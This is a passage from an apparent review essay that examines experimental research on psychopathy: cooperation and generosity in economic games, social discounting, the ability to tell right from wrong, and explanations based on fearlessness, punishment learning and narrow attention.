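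Rilling, Glenn and colleagues used a partner of this kind in *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*. Thirty people from Emory University believed they were playing 20 rounds with each of two people they had just met, but a computer made the partners' choices. Psychopathy scores on one questionnaire correlated with cooperation at −0.28, which was not significant, and scores on another at −0.06. On the first questionnaire, the correlation was −0.58 among the 15 men and −0.13 among the 15 women, but these groups are too small to establish a sex difference.

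The high-scoring men tended to defect just after both players had cooperated, and their partners then punished them for it, so they weren't being cleverly selfish. High scorers reported only slightly less guilt after exploiting a partner, with a correlation of −0.12 between guilt and psychopathy on both questionnaires. Low guilt is supposed to be central to psychopathy, so either these students weren't very psychopathic or they knew what they ought to say.

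Mokros, Menner and colleagues (2008), in *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards*, tested a more relevant group, criminal psychopaths in high-security psychiatric hospitals. Playing against a computer, the patients defected much more often than healthy adults from the general population, and they earned more. Defection was at least profitable here, so the patients evidently gave normal weight to their own winnings. But the comparison group had no history of crime or confinement, either of which could affect how much someone trusts a partner.

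Prisoners often cooperate. In *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, inmates cooperated in 55 per cent of their choices in a prisoner's dilemma and repaid a partner's trust about two-thirds of the time. Studies of psychopathy and cooperation have produced inconsistent results. *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes one of the earliest studies, in which men high in psychopathic traits were no more likely to defect than other men.

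A better design compares single and repeated games. In *Investigating social-contextual determinants of cooperation in incarcerated violent offenders*, violent offenders and a control group decided how much money to share with a partner. Offenders shared less overall, but expecting to meet the partner again increased sharing by about the same amount in both groups. Among the offenders, those with more psychopathic traits were less cooperative in single encounters. Giving little weight to other people's interests while paying ordinary attention to one's own would produce this pattern. Pooled results from many economic experiments also show that people with more psychopathic traits cooperate less but take the risk of retaliation into account about as much as other people do.

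Some people with psychopathic traits may also choose whom to cheat. In *The strategy of psychopathy*, Gervais, Kline and colleagues (2013) had strangers talk before playing a single, unannounced prisoner's dilemma. People who scored higher on callousness and manipulation were more likely to defect against partners who had interrupted them or with whom they had found little in common. These traits made less difference with other partners, so a single value of w would not capture how their behavior varies from partner to partner.

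### Giving money away and refusing it

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money however he likes and the other has to accept the split. Nobody can retaliate, so the amount the first player gives is a fairly direct measure of his generosity. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero.

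Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman (2010), in *Economic decision-making in psychopathy*, had prisoners play the dictator and ultimatum games. Primary psychopaths, the callous type with little anxiety, gave away less in the dictator game than secondary psychopaths or other prisoners did. They were also more likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Their low giving fits a reduced concern for other people's interests. Mere indifference doesn't explain the rejections, because an indifferent player would take the money whatever the other player got. They gave up their own money to stop somebody else from coming out ahead, which looks more like resentment or pride.

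People may also share to avoid feeling guilty about disappointing someone, which economists call guilt aversion. Guilt aversion depends on what the other person expects, whereas sympathy depends on how well they are doing. *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness*, a study of the general population, found that people with more psychopathic traits were less guilt-averse and less trustworthy. Low giving in a dictator game could therefore come from weak guilt aversion, weak sympathy or both.

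### Paying to prevent pain and working for others

None of these games tests whether a person who gives little weight to others gives a normal weight to himself. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) addressed this in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*. Their participants chose between options with different amounts of money and different numbers of painful electric shocks. The participant always received the money, but sometimes he would get the shocks and sometimes a stranger would. In its simplest form, the value of choosing the more painful and more profitable option is

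ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is harm aversion, which runs from 0 to 1. A person considers only the money when κ is 0 and only the shocks when κ is 1. In between, he accepts the extra shocks if each one earns more than κ/(1 − κ) units of money, which is a quarter of a unit when κ is 0.2 and one unit when κ is 0.5.

Each participant had one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's. People with more psychopathic traits had a lower κ for both. If the traits reduced only concern for others, only the κ for the stranger would be lower. Perhaps pain in general bothers these people less, as Blair's later theory would suggest, or perhaps they care more about money, which would also lower both. Most participants demanded more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves, so κ would have to drop a lot to produce complete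 indifference to the stranger's pain.

In *Prosocial apathy for helping others when effort is required*, Lockwood, Hamonet and colleagues (2017) asked people to squeeze a handle to earn rewards for themselves or for somebody else. They modelled the value of an offer as the reward minus K times the square of the effort, with a separate K for each recipient. Most people were less willing to work hard for the other person, and when they did agree to, they squeezed less hard than for themselves. The people least motivated to help had more psychopathic traits. This is better evidence of a specific lack of concern, because comparing each person's effort for somebody else with his effort for himself accounts for how lazy or keen on rewards he is.

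Both experiments measured traits in people outside prisons and clinics. Their results conflict on whether the problem is limited to other people's interests. This might be because one experiment used pain and the other used hard work, and someone could be unusually tolerant of one but not the other.

### How concern falls with social distance

The largest study of how much weight people give to other people's interests is Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025), *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*. Social discounting means caring less about people the more distant they are. Participants imagined a list of 100 people, from the person closest to them at number 1 to a stranger at number 100, and named real people for seven of the positions. For each of the seven, they made nine hypothetical choices between keeping a sum from $75 to $155 and splitting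 $150 equally with that person.

The point at which someone switches from keeping to sharing shows how much he would give up. Nero and colleagues fitted these amounts to the curve

v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

where v is the amount given up, N is the person's position on the list, V₀ is the amount at which the curve starts, and k is how steeply generosity falls. The high-psychopathy group had 288 people, all in roughly the top 5 per cent of American adults on a questionnaire, and the control group had 427. The high-psychopathy group's curve was much steeper, by 0.91 of a standard deviation.

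These results can be converted into the weight w, because a person who gives up v dollars so that somebody else gets $75 values the other person's money at v/75 of his own. The following estimates use the average values of log k and the fitted starting value of about $86 from the study's supplement, *Severity of Psychopathy in a Community-Recruited Sample*.

| Recipient | Amount given up by controls | Their w | Amount given up by high-psychopathy group | Their w |
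|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest person (N = 1) | $81 | 1.08 | $64 | 0.85 |
| Number 10 | $52 | 0.69 | $19 | 0.25 |
| Stranger (N = 100) | $11 | 0.15 | $2 | 0.03 |

On these figures, a typical person in the high-psychopathy group cares almost nothing for strangers but a good deal for whoever is closest to him. Even the controls would do little for a stranger. In dollars, the two groups differ most over people in the middle of the list, such as friends and colleagues.

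Two things make the top row less trustworthy. The curve starts at the same height for both groups, which tends to make them look similar near the beginning. The closest person is also often a husband or wife, whose money the participant may expect to share, so giving that person $75 could partly benefit the participant too.

A greater love of money could explain some of the difference between the groups. But if it explained all of it, the high-psychopathy group's weights would be lower by the same proportion at every social distance. Their weights are about four-fifths of the controls' for the closest person and one-fifth for the stranger. This suggests that attitudes toward other people also play a part, though the shared starting point would exaggerate the pattern.

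Inattention is a less likely explanation here than in ordinary life, because each choice named the recipient and stated what he or she would get. The task therefore resembles the attention test described earlier, and high scorers still gave less. But participants could read a friend's name without thinking about how the friend would feel, and nobody asked them to think about that.

When the researchers considered all three parts of the psychopathy questionnaire together, meanness predicted steeper discounting, but boldness and disinhibition did not. This supports the argument about values because it connects low concern for others with the callous side of psychopathy rather than with poor self-control. Participants who did better on a short reasoning test also discounted slightly more steeply when the researchers held psychopathy and other factors constant. Nero and colleagues cite other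 research in which more intelligent people were more generous. Still, this result is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning ability by itself made people care about others.

Low concern for others, as measured by discounting, explained surprisingly little of the difference between the groups in antisocial behaviour, about 4 per cent. It did not reliably explain any of the link between psychopathy and antisocial behaviour when the researchers treated psychopathy as a continuous trait, and the 4 per cent was no longer significant when they excluded people who had changed groups because of their scores. Choices about imaginary money may be a poor guide to how someone treats people, or most of the antisocial behaviour may have other causes, such as impulsiveness.

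### Volunteers and patients

Nero and colleagues found their participants mainly through the information site Psychopathy Is, which invited visitors with very high questionnaire scores to take part. These people had gone looking for information about psychopathy, and some may have liked the idea of being psychopaths. Because the money in the study was imaginary, a participant who wanted to seem ruthless could keep it without real consequences.

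The researchers checked the questionnaire by interviewing 44 of the group with a shorter version of the PCL-R. The average score was 14.3 out of 24, below the traditional cut-off of 18 for psychopathy. Scores on the interview and the questionnaire correlated at 0.49, so they shared about a quarter of their variation. This is much closer agreement than other researchers have found for callous traits, but it applies to total scores, which also include impulsiveness and antisocial conduct. In the group, 86 per cent admitted to at least one crime, and 32 per cent had a conviction.

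Student samples are even further from clinical psychopathy. Nero and colleagues describe three earlier studies of social discounting in undergraduates, two of which found that people with more psychopathic traits were less generous. They say the third, *A multi-method investigation of motive dispositions*, found no relationship, but its abstract reports a negative one. Either way, the effects were small. Nero and colleagues argue that too few students have high enough scores to reveal a strong relationship. That is plausible, but their task also differed from the one the students did, and the larger effect they found could partly reflect how they recruited participants.

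If the effect were stronger among people with more extreme scores, student samples would understate the difference, which would make it easier to generalise from volunteers to patients. But in the high-psychopathy group, people who discounted more steeply were more antisocial, while among the controls there was no such connection. The same score on a test of generosity may therefore mean different things in different groups.

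Experiments on offenders could settle the question, but few have been done. *Social decision-making in highly psychopathic offenders* describes an August 2022 search that found 807 studies, only 16 of which had examined how offenders assessed for psychopathy treated other people in real or simulated interactions.

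## Telling right from wrong

Someone who gives little weight to other people might not know that hurting them is wrong, and Cleckley thought this was the case. He compared his patient to a colour-blind person, and wrote that the patient could repeat the right words but had no way to realise that he didn't understand them. If Cleckley was right, someone who doubts that social motivation is a separate part of human values could argue that psychopathic people lack a kind of knowledge, and that understanding morality would give them the missing motive. But if they know right from wrong about as well as other people do, intelligence and moral knowledge are not enough to make someone care.

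### The moral/conventional task

The best-known test of this knowledge asks people about broken rules. If pupils normally have to raise their hands before speaking, nearly everyone says it would be all right to speak without doing so if the teacher allowed it. Most people say it would not be all right to hit another child, even with the teacher's permission. Psychologists call the rule about raising hands conventional and the rule against hitting moral. People usually consider it more serious to break a moral rule, and explain that doing so is wrong because it hurts someone. Sackris cites research in which children as young as three could tell the two kinds of rule apart.

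In 1995 Blair gave the task to 10 psychopathic men in a treatment facility. His theory implies that people who feel no unease at others' distress will treat hitting as only a breach of convention. Six of the ten did fail to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but they treated both as moral wrongs, the opposite of what the theory implies.

Sackris suggests that the men wanted to seem especially moral because they were locked up. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that they understood the distinction. A man who understood it would probably realise that insisting on raised hands after the teacher has dropped the rule wouldn't make him look more moral, while a man who didn't might condemn everything to be safe. Ten men are too few to show which explanation is right.

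Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tested 109 prisoners with a forced-choice version of the task, designed so that a man would gain nothing by calling every act serious. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the men performed, but IQ and some individual facets of psychopathy did. The null result for total scores may therefore not hold for people who specifically lack guilt or sympathy.

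Sackris overstates the case when he writes that attempts to replicate Blair's result have failed "without exception". One of the five studies he cites, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), used moral dilemmas instead of the task Blair used. Cima and her co-authors also point out that young people with psychopathic traits make unusual judgments on that task, but tend to call most acts permissible, whereas the adults in Blair's study called most of them forbidden. They add that those adults answered questions written for children.

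The task may not measure moral understanding very well in any case. *Psychopaths and blame* argues that the task's criteria don't always occur together. Pinching someone hurts, but it is less serious than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. Boxers can waive their right not to be punched, even though the rule against punching people is a moral one. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong because God forbids it bases morality on an authority, but he isn't ignorant of morality.

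### Sacrificing one person to save several

Other researchers use dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can flip a switch to send it towards one person instead. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge. Most people find flipping the switch more acceptable, though one person dies either way. If an emotional reaction to harming someone with one's own hands explains the difference, psychopathic people should be more willing to push than other people.

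Cima and colleagues gave 21 such dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men from the general population in the Netherlands. All three groups were more willing to do harm at a distance than with their own hands, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic men. So the psychopathic men gave roughly normal answers despite their weak stress response.

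The study could easily have missed a real difference. With groups this small, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the psychopathic men and the general population only if that difference was at least about 0.9 of a standard deviation. On average, the psychopathic men were more willing to cause harm in 8 of the 11 dilemmas in which harming one person with one's own hands helps others. The article also gives the psychopathic group an average PCL-R score of 27.08 and a standard deviation of 8.61. Those figures can't both be right if everyone in the group scored at least 26, as the study's cut-off required.

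Koenigs and colleagues (2012) did find a difference in a study of 48 prisoners. Psychopathic men were more willing than others to accept harm at a distance, but only those with low anxiety were also more willing to accept harm done with their own hands. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) puts the correlation between psychopathy and accepting the sacrifice in that study at 0.33. The result for men with low anxiety fits the idea that primary psychopaths are the ones who lack a motive.

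A person can accept the sacrifice and still know right from wrong. Some moral philosophers would push the man because they think five lives matter more than one, and a callous person might push him because he doesn't mind. Responses to these dilemmas can show that someone weighs harm differently, but they don't test whether he knows right from wrong, because the dilemmas have no agreed right answer.

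The wording of the question may matter too. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you...?", which is closer to asking about choice than about right and wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) asked 102 students both whether each sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially traits related to weak emotion, were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice, but no more likely to call it acceptable.

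This is what we would expect of people who know what is right but care less about doing it. But one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two relationships differ. Cima and colleagues also asked the question about choice and found no effect, which fits this explanation poorly. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of offenders, total scores again had no meaningful relationship with moral decisions, while the four facets were related to those decisions in contrasting ways.

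### Judging accidents

Grace is touring a chemical plant with a friend, who asks for sugar in her coffee. Grace adds white powder from a container labelled "sugar". The powder is poison, and the friend dies. In another version, the container is labelled "toxic" and Grace adds the powder believing the label, but it is sugar and the friend is fine.

In *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) gave 48 stories like these to 20 psychopathic prisoners and 25 prisoners with low PCL-R scores. The two groups had almost the same average IQ, about 102. The men rated each act from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable).

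| Type of act | Other prisoners | Psychopathic prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm that happened | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| Intended harm that failed | 2.41 | 2.40 |
| Accidental harm | 3.84 | 4.63 |
| No harm intended or done | 6.02 | 6.17 |

The groups gave almost identical ratings except for accidents, which the psychopathic men judged about 0.6 of a standard deviation more leniently. Young and colleagues suggest that the victim's suffering makes most people blame Grace a little even though she is innocent, and that psychopathic men don't have this reaction. They also mention that the men may have concentrated on what Grace intended and paid little attention to what happened.

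The correlations give little support to the explanation based on suffering. Across all 64 prisoners, including 19 with intermediate scores, leniency about accidents had a correlation of 0.22 with total psychopathy, which was not significant. A weak response to suffering should show up most clearly in the affective facet. But that facet had the lowest correlation of the four, at 0.08, while charm and manipulation had the highest, at 0.24. Differences of this size could be due to chance, so a larger study might still support the explanation.

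Forgiving Grace is also arguably the better judgment, as Young and colleagues acknowledge. Few people who thought about it calmly would call her wicked. If the psychopathic men lacked anything, it was a feeling that makes other people judge her slightly too harshly.

The evidence of a real gap is better when the harm is fear. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits were more closely related to judgments about frightening people than to judgments about injuring them. Participants' predictions of how a frightening remark would make them feel statistically accounted for part of the relationship. Someone who wouldn't be scared by a threat may honestly see less wrong in making one. The study had only about 40 participants, all from the general community, but it suggests how a difference in feeling could lead to a mistaken moral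 judgment.

### Which concerns people count as moral

Moral foundations questionnaires measure how much people weigh certain concerns when they decide whether something is wrong, usually these five: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. In 2009 Glenn, Iyer and colleagues gave one to 2,172 people online and found that those with more psychopathic traits cared less about harm and fairness. In 2011 Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl found the same pattern in 222 prisoners assessed with the PCL-R.

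Marshall and colleagues combined these with four other studies, for a total of 4,294 people. Psychopathy correlated at −0.26 with concern about harm, −0.17 with fairness, −0.15 with purity, −0.14 with authority and −0.07 with loyalty, though the correlation with loyalty was not significant. The correlation with harm was the strongest, but not reliably stronger than the others, so psychopathic people may just care somewhat less about moral considerations in general. Psychopathy accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation even in concern about harm.

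These answers are about priorities. A person can know that other people consider suffering important and still report that it matters little to him.

### How large the differences are

In their main analysis, Marshall and colleagues pooled 27 samples with a total of 4,376 people who answered sacrificial dilemmas or tests of moral reasoning. The reasoning tests are based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. In a typical item, a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug, and people rank the reasons for and against stealing it. Reasons based on self-interest count as less advanced than those based on general principles such as human rights.

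The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14, so psychopathy accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in answers. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning. Both are described as significant in the abstract, but the one for moral reasoning is not significant in the results section. The average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. That difference fell just short of significance, but the true figure may be lower than 0.14.

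The average counts both self-interested reasoning and sacrificing one person to save five as deficits, although they are quite different. Results also varied widely between samples, from −0.41 to 0.67, and about 85 per cent of that variation was beyond what chance would explain. One small unpublished study even found that violent offenders with more affective traits appealed to advanced moral reasons more often than others did. The analysis makes a large, general deficit unlikely but can't rule out a specific one.

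In 2020 Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths reviewed 25 years of research on people diagnosed using the PCL-R and related tests. They concluded, as quoted by Sackris, that psychopaths appear "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgments. Small studies can't establish that the two groups are equally capable, and Sackris describes an exception. In 2016 Fede and colleagues showed people words for acts such as stealing, charity and euthanasia, and psychopathic participants were more likely to label wrong acts "not wrong".

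Sackris considers the evidence for moral colour-blindness mixed at best and non-existent at worst. He also argues that the idea was never very plausible. If psychopathic people had lost only their moral judgment, the brain would need a system that makes only moral judgments. Neuroscientists have found no such system, and moral judgment seems to rely on the same processes as other judgments.

His reading of the experiments is mostly right, but the second argument proves less than he thinks. A general fault can cause a specific disability, as with the deafness in the Costa Rican family. Similarly, a weak response to distress could distort judgments about harm more than judgments about food or clothes, even if no part of the brain is devoted to morality. The response doesn't have to be missing altogether. In a 2022 article listed by PhilPapers, Larsen objects that theories of moral blindness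 tend to assume, without justification, that psychopaths have no emotions at all.

Age may also matter. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that young offenders with psychopathic traits had a wider range of problems with moral reasoning than adults do. It suggests that their reasoning may mature, or that they may get better at giving acceptable answers. But in the two adolescent samples that Marshall and colleagues included, those with more psychopathic traits gave fewer unusual answers. Researchers would have to follow the same people into adulthood to find out whether moral knowledge develops late.

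### Understanding morality or knowing what others call wrong

An atheist can learn which foods a religion forbids without thinking it wrong to eat them. Psychopathic people might know about morality in the same way. If so, they would still get perfect scores on most of the tests used so far.

*Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment that tried to test whether people with more psychopathic traits make unusual moral judgments because they misunderstand what society accepts or because they have different standards. American online workers read dilemmas and said either whether they personally found an act acceptable or whether society would. If misunderstanding were the only cause, answers to both questions should be equally unusual, but if different standards were the only cause, only the personal answers should be. The results suggested that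 both explanations are partly right.

However, part of the apparent misunderstanding could come from personal standards. People often assume that others think as they do, so a man who sees nothing wrong with an act may overestimate how many people agree with him.

Asking about unfamiliar acts would be a harder test. Suppose researchers described a fictional illness that makes the smell of oranges agonising. No child learns a rule against peeling an orange beside someone with this illness. A person who had only memorised a list of wrong acts would see no problem with doing so, while someone who understood why hurting people is wrong would recognise that this is wrong too. The table shows how different people should answer if they are honest.

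| Person | Society's view of hitting | Society's view of peeling the orange | His own view of peeling the orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the rules | Gets it wrong | Gets it wrong | Acceptable |
| Has memorised the rules | Gets it right | Gets it wrong | Acceptable |
| Understands the rules but rejects them | Gets it right | Gets it right | Acceptable |
| Accepts the rules but doesn't care enough to follow them | Gets it right | Gets it right | Wrong |

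Existing research suggests that memorised rules don't fully explain how psychopathic people tell right from wrong. In Young's experiment, psychopathic prisoners judged failed attempts to harm someone just as other prisoners did, even though nobody learns a rule for a scenario like the one about powder in a chemical plant. They could apply the idea of a bad intention to a new situation, although going through the courts had given them some practice at judging intentions.

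It is harder to tell whether psychopathic people reject moral rules or accept them without caring enough. They show less concern about harm on the moral foundations questionnaires, which suggests that some of them partly reject the rules. Tassy's students had normal views about what was acceptable, so they look more like people who accept the rules. *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions* offers similar evidence. Among its 32 participants, psychopathic traits had no significant relationship with ratings of how wrong everyday misdeeds were, but a study of that size would miss a correlation of 0.35 about half the time. Some philosophers, called internalists, would also deny that a person can sincerely hold a moral judgment without ever being motivated by it.

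Cima and colleagues summed up their findings as "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care". The first half of this claim is well supported for adults judging ordinary, deliberate harm, but less so for adolescents or for threats that cause fear. Their experiment did not test the second half, because it did not measure how much anyone cared. To check whether the men were lying about the dilemmas, the researchers also gave them a questionnaire about the importance of things like keeping promises and not stealing. The groups' scores were similar, but this does not rule out lying, because the men could have lied on the questionnaire too.

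The experiments with money and electric shocks are better evidence about caring. In those experiments, people with more psychopathic traits usually gave less weight to others, but not zero. "They mostly know, and they care less" is therefore closer to the evidence. To test it properly, researchers would have to ask people how wrong it is to hurt someone for money, then offer the same people money to do it.

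## Fear, punishment and concern for one's own future

Many psychopathic people look after themselves worse than others do, which suggests that they lack more than concern for other people. Hare wrote about a man who wanted beer for a party, found that he had forgotten his wallet, and bludgeoned the shopkeeper to avoid paying. The attack was cruel, and the man also risked years in prison for some beer. In Vice's *Study says psychopaths do feel remorse*, the psychologist Joshua Buckholtz said that psychopaths make choices that are "bad for us and bad for them".

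Psychologists have explained such choices by too little fear, trouble learning from punishment, and a tendency to focus on a goal and miss the danger. None of these faults is specifically social. If one of them also causes callousness, psychopathy is a poor example of an otherwise normal mind that lacks a social motive.

### Too little fear

Cleckley described the typical psychopath as "incapable of anxiety", according to *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* The American psychologist David Lykken tested this in his doctoral research, published in 1957. He sounded a buzzer before giving people electric shocks and measured how much they sweated. After a few shocks, most people start to sweat when they hear the buzzer. The psychopathic participants sweated less.

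The Society for Psychophysiological Research's *SPR Award, 1998* also describes a maze that Lykken built out of pinball parts. At each of its 20 steps, one of four options was correct and led to the next step, and one of the three wrong options gave a shock. Psychopathic participants learned the correct options as quickly as other people, so they were neither slow nor lazy, but they were worse at avoiding the shocks. Psychologists call this a deficit in passive avoidance, which means learning not to do something.

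Lykken concluded that psychopaths feel little fear when they expect punishment. His explanation resembles Blair's violence inhibition mechanism, except that the child learns from his own punishment instead of the victim's tears. An ordinary boy who gets into trouble for stealing feels uneasy the next time he is tempted, and the unease holds him back. A boy who feels no unease has to remember what happened and decide that the risk isn't worth it.

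In a 1970 experiment that Arnett and Smith summarise, Schmauk gave primary psychopaths a version of the maze with different penalties. The psychopaths sweated less than other people when they might get a shock or when the experimenter might say "wrong". They did not sweat significantly less when they stood to lose something. Shocks aren't social, so the weak response wasn't limited to social penalties, but general fearlessness doesn't easily explain the result for losses. The weak response to "wrong" is also some of the only evidence about how psychopathic people react to disapproval, rather than how much they enjoy praise.

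More recent experiments have produced conflicting results about who has the weak fear response. *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* reports that criminals with higher PCL-R scores sweated less when they saw a face that signalled something unpleasant, and that the affective facet was most strongly related to this. Those with the weakest responses still rated that face more negatively than the safe one. They may have known which face to dislike without feeling any dread, or they may have given the rating they thought was normal.

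In *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, however, primary psychopaths learned to fear the signal and secondary psychopaths didn't. Lykken's hypothesis predicts the opposite, since it holds that primary psychopaths are the fearless ones. The secondary psychopaths responded much like low-anxiety people in the control group. If people without psychopathy can have the same weak response, that response can't be enough to make someone psychopathic. Research on children hasn't settled the matter either. *Skin Conductance Responses to a Discrete Threat in Virtual Reality* attributes some of the confusion to inconsistent definitions and measures of fear.

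Even if Lykken was right, weak fear is different from neglecting one's future. The shocks in his maze came immediately, so δ, the weight a person gives to his later interests, made no difference. People also avoid many things without being afraid of them, as when they take an umbrella to stay dry.

### Trouble learning from punishment

In Blair's later theory, the problem lies in how psychopathic people learn. *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy* (Blair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2004) tested this with a game played by 19 psychopathic people and 21 others. Eight numbers appeared on a screen one at a time, ten times each, and the player could press a key or do nothing. Pressing for four of the numbers earned 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. Someone who pressed every time would finish with zero, while someone who pressed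 every time for the winning numbers but only once for each losing number would finish with 36,909.

Players can make two kinds of mistake. An omission error is failing to press for a good number, and a passive avoidance error is pressing for a bad one. Both groups made fewer omission errors when more points were at stake, and the psychopathic players did about as well as the others. But the psychopathic players made more passive avoidance errors. The other players were more careful with numbers that carried large losses, whereas the psychopathic players pressed for the number that lost them 2,000 points about as readily as for the number that lost them 1.

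This version of the penalty test described earlier is useful because it shows how behaviour changes as the penalty grows. Impatience can't explain the errors, because the points disappeared immediately, and neither can lack of sympathy, because the players lost their own points.

*Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* reports on the same game with 65 men: offenders with antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy, offenders with the disorder but not psychopathy, and non-offenders. Both groups of offenders tended to press for more bad numbers than the non-offenders did, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The size of the penalty made no reliable difference in any group, so the experiment didn't reproduce the normal caution about large losses and couldn't show that psychopaths lack it. If the difference between offenders and non-offenders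 was real, it seems to have been related more to antisocial conduct than to the callousness that distinguishes psychopathic offenders from other offenders.

### Attention that misses the danger

Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, thinks psychopathic people can feel fear but don't notice threats while they are busy with something else. In *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (1986), he and David Kosson had 60 prisoners play a game in which they had to respond to some signals and not to others. In one version the men could win or lose money. In the other they could only lose it, so their only aim was to avoid punishment. Psychopathic men made more passive avoidance errors, meaning they responded when they should have held back, than nonpsychopathic men in the first version but not in the second.

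A man who didn't fear losses, or couldn't learn from them, should have had trouble with both versions. But if each version had about 15 psychopathic men and 15 others, the experiment would probably have missed a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations, so the result for the second version is weak evidence that the groups were equal.

Newman and colleagues ran a better test in 2010 with 125 prisoners. They measured how hard the men blinked at a sudden noise, a reflex that is stronger when people are afraid and is difficult to fake. Psychopathic men had a normal fear response when the task made them concentrate on the signal for a shock, but a much weaker response than other prisoners when it made them concentrate on something else. The results were essentially the same when the researchers used Factor 1 scores instead of total scores.

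Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman (2011), in *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders*, then varied the timing in a new group of 87 prisoners. Each trial went like this:

1. A coloured box and a letter N appeared, one shortly after the other. A red box meant that a shock was possible, and a green box meant that the man was safe.
2. In some blocks of trials the man had to report the colour of the box. In others he had to report whether the letter was a capital.
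3. The thing he had to report came first in half the blocks and second in the other half.

Psychopathic men had a weak fear response only when they had to report the letter and it came before the box. Baskin-Sommers and her colleagues compare this to a bottleneck that keeps out other information once a psychopathic man is working on something. Poor learning and fearlessness don't easily explain the result. The researchers told the men what the colours meant, so there was nothing to learn, and a fearless man should have had a weak response in all four conditions.

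| Explanation | Fear when the threat is the man's task | Fear when he is already busy | Avoiding losses when nothing can be won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little fear | Weak | Weak | Poor |
| Trouble learning from punishment | Normal if told what to fear | Normal if told what to fear | Poor |
| Narrow attention | Normal | Weak | Normal |

The evidence from brain scans is less convincing. Larson, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues (2013), in *The interplay of attention and emotion*, repeated the experiment in a scanner with 24 psychopathic prisoners and 25 others. The groups' amygdala activity differed only when the letter came first and the men had to report it. In that condition, the other prisoners' activity was almost identical for red and green boxes, while the psychopathic men's fell when the box was red. So the scans don't show ordinary men becoming afraid while psychopathic men stayed calm.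 Larson and colleagues suggest that the mental effort of the task reduced everyone's amygdala response, which is possible, but it makes the blinks better evidence than the scans.

Of the three explanations, narrow attention fits these experiments best. But most of the supporting experiments come from one group of researchers, so the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Fearlessness in Psychopathy* goes too far in calling this explanation convincingly demonstrated. It also mentions preliminary evidence that training can reduce the fear deficit.

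### Sweating and heart rate

*Born this way?* reports that Lorber pooled 95 studies and found that psychopathic people sweat less at rest, during tasks and in response to events. He found no significant effect for heart rate when he considered psychopathy and aggression separately. Portnoy and Farrington pooled 114 studies of antisocial behaviour in general and found that it went with a low resting heart rate, though results differed depending on how the behaviour was measured.

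The most recent review, *Heart rate and skin conductance associations with physical aggression* (de Looff, Cornet and colleagues, 2022), calls resting heart rate the best-replicated biological correlate of antisocial behaviour. Yet researchers who pooled studies comparing young people with and without serious conduct problems found a difference in sweating during tasks but none in heart rate. In *No Association Between Autonomic Functioning and Psychopathy and Aggression*, Zijlmans, Marhe and colleagues (2021) tested 112 young men with multiple problems of the kind that might lead to crime, and found no link between psychopathy and any of four bodily measures, including heart rate and sweating.

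On the whole, weak sweating is more closely associated with psychopathy, and a slow heart rate with antisocial conduct. Neither helps much in choosing between the explanations, because a person might sweat little if he wasn't afraid or if he hadn't noticed the threat. Larson and colleagues cite an experiment in which psychopathic offenders sweated less than others at signs of punishment while pursuing a reward, but not when avoiding punishment came first. Byrnes also uses low arousal to explain callousness, and his explanation has the same ambiguity.

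### Stronger rewards

A person may also ignore a danger because he wants something very badly. Buckholtz, Treadway and colleagues gave amphetamine to 30 volunteers with no history of drug abuse and measured how much dopamine it released in the nucleus accumbens, a small brain region involved in wanting rewards (*Mesolimbic dopamine reward system hypersensitivity in individuals with psychopathic traits*, 2010). Volunteers with more impulsive and antisocial traits released more dopamine there.

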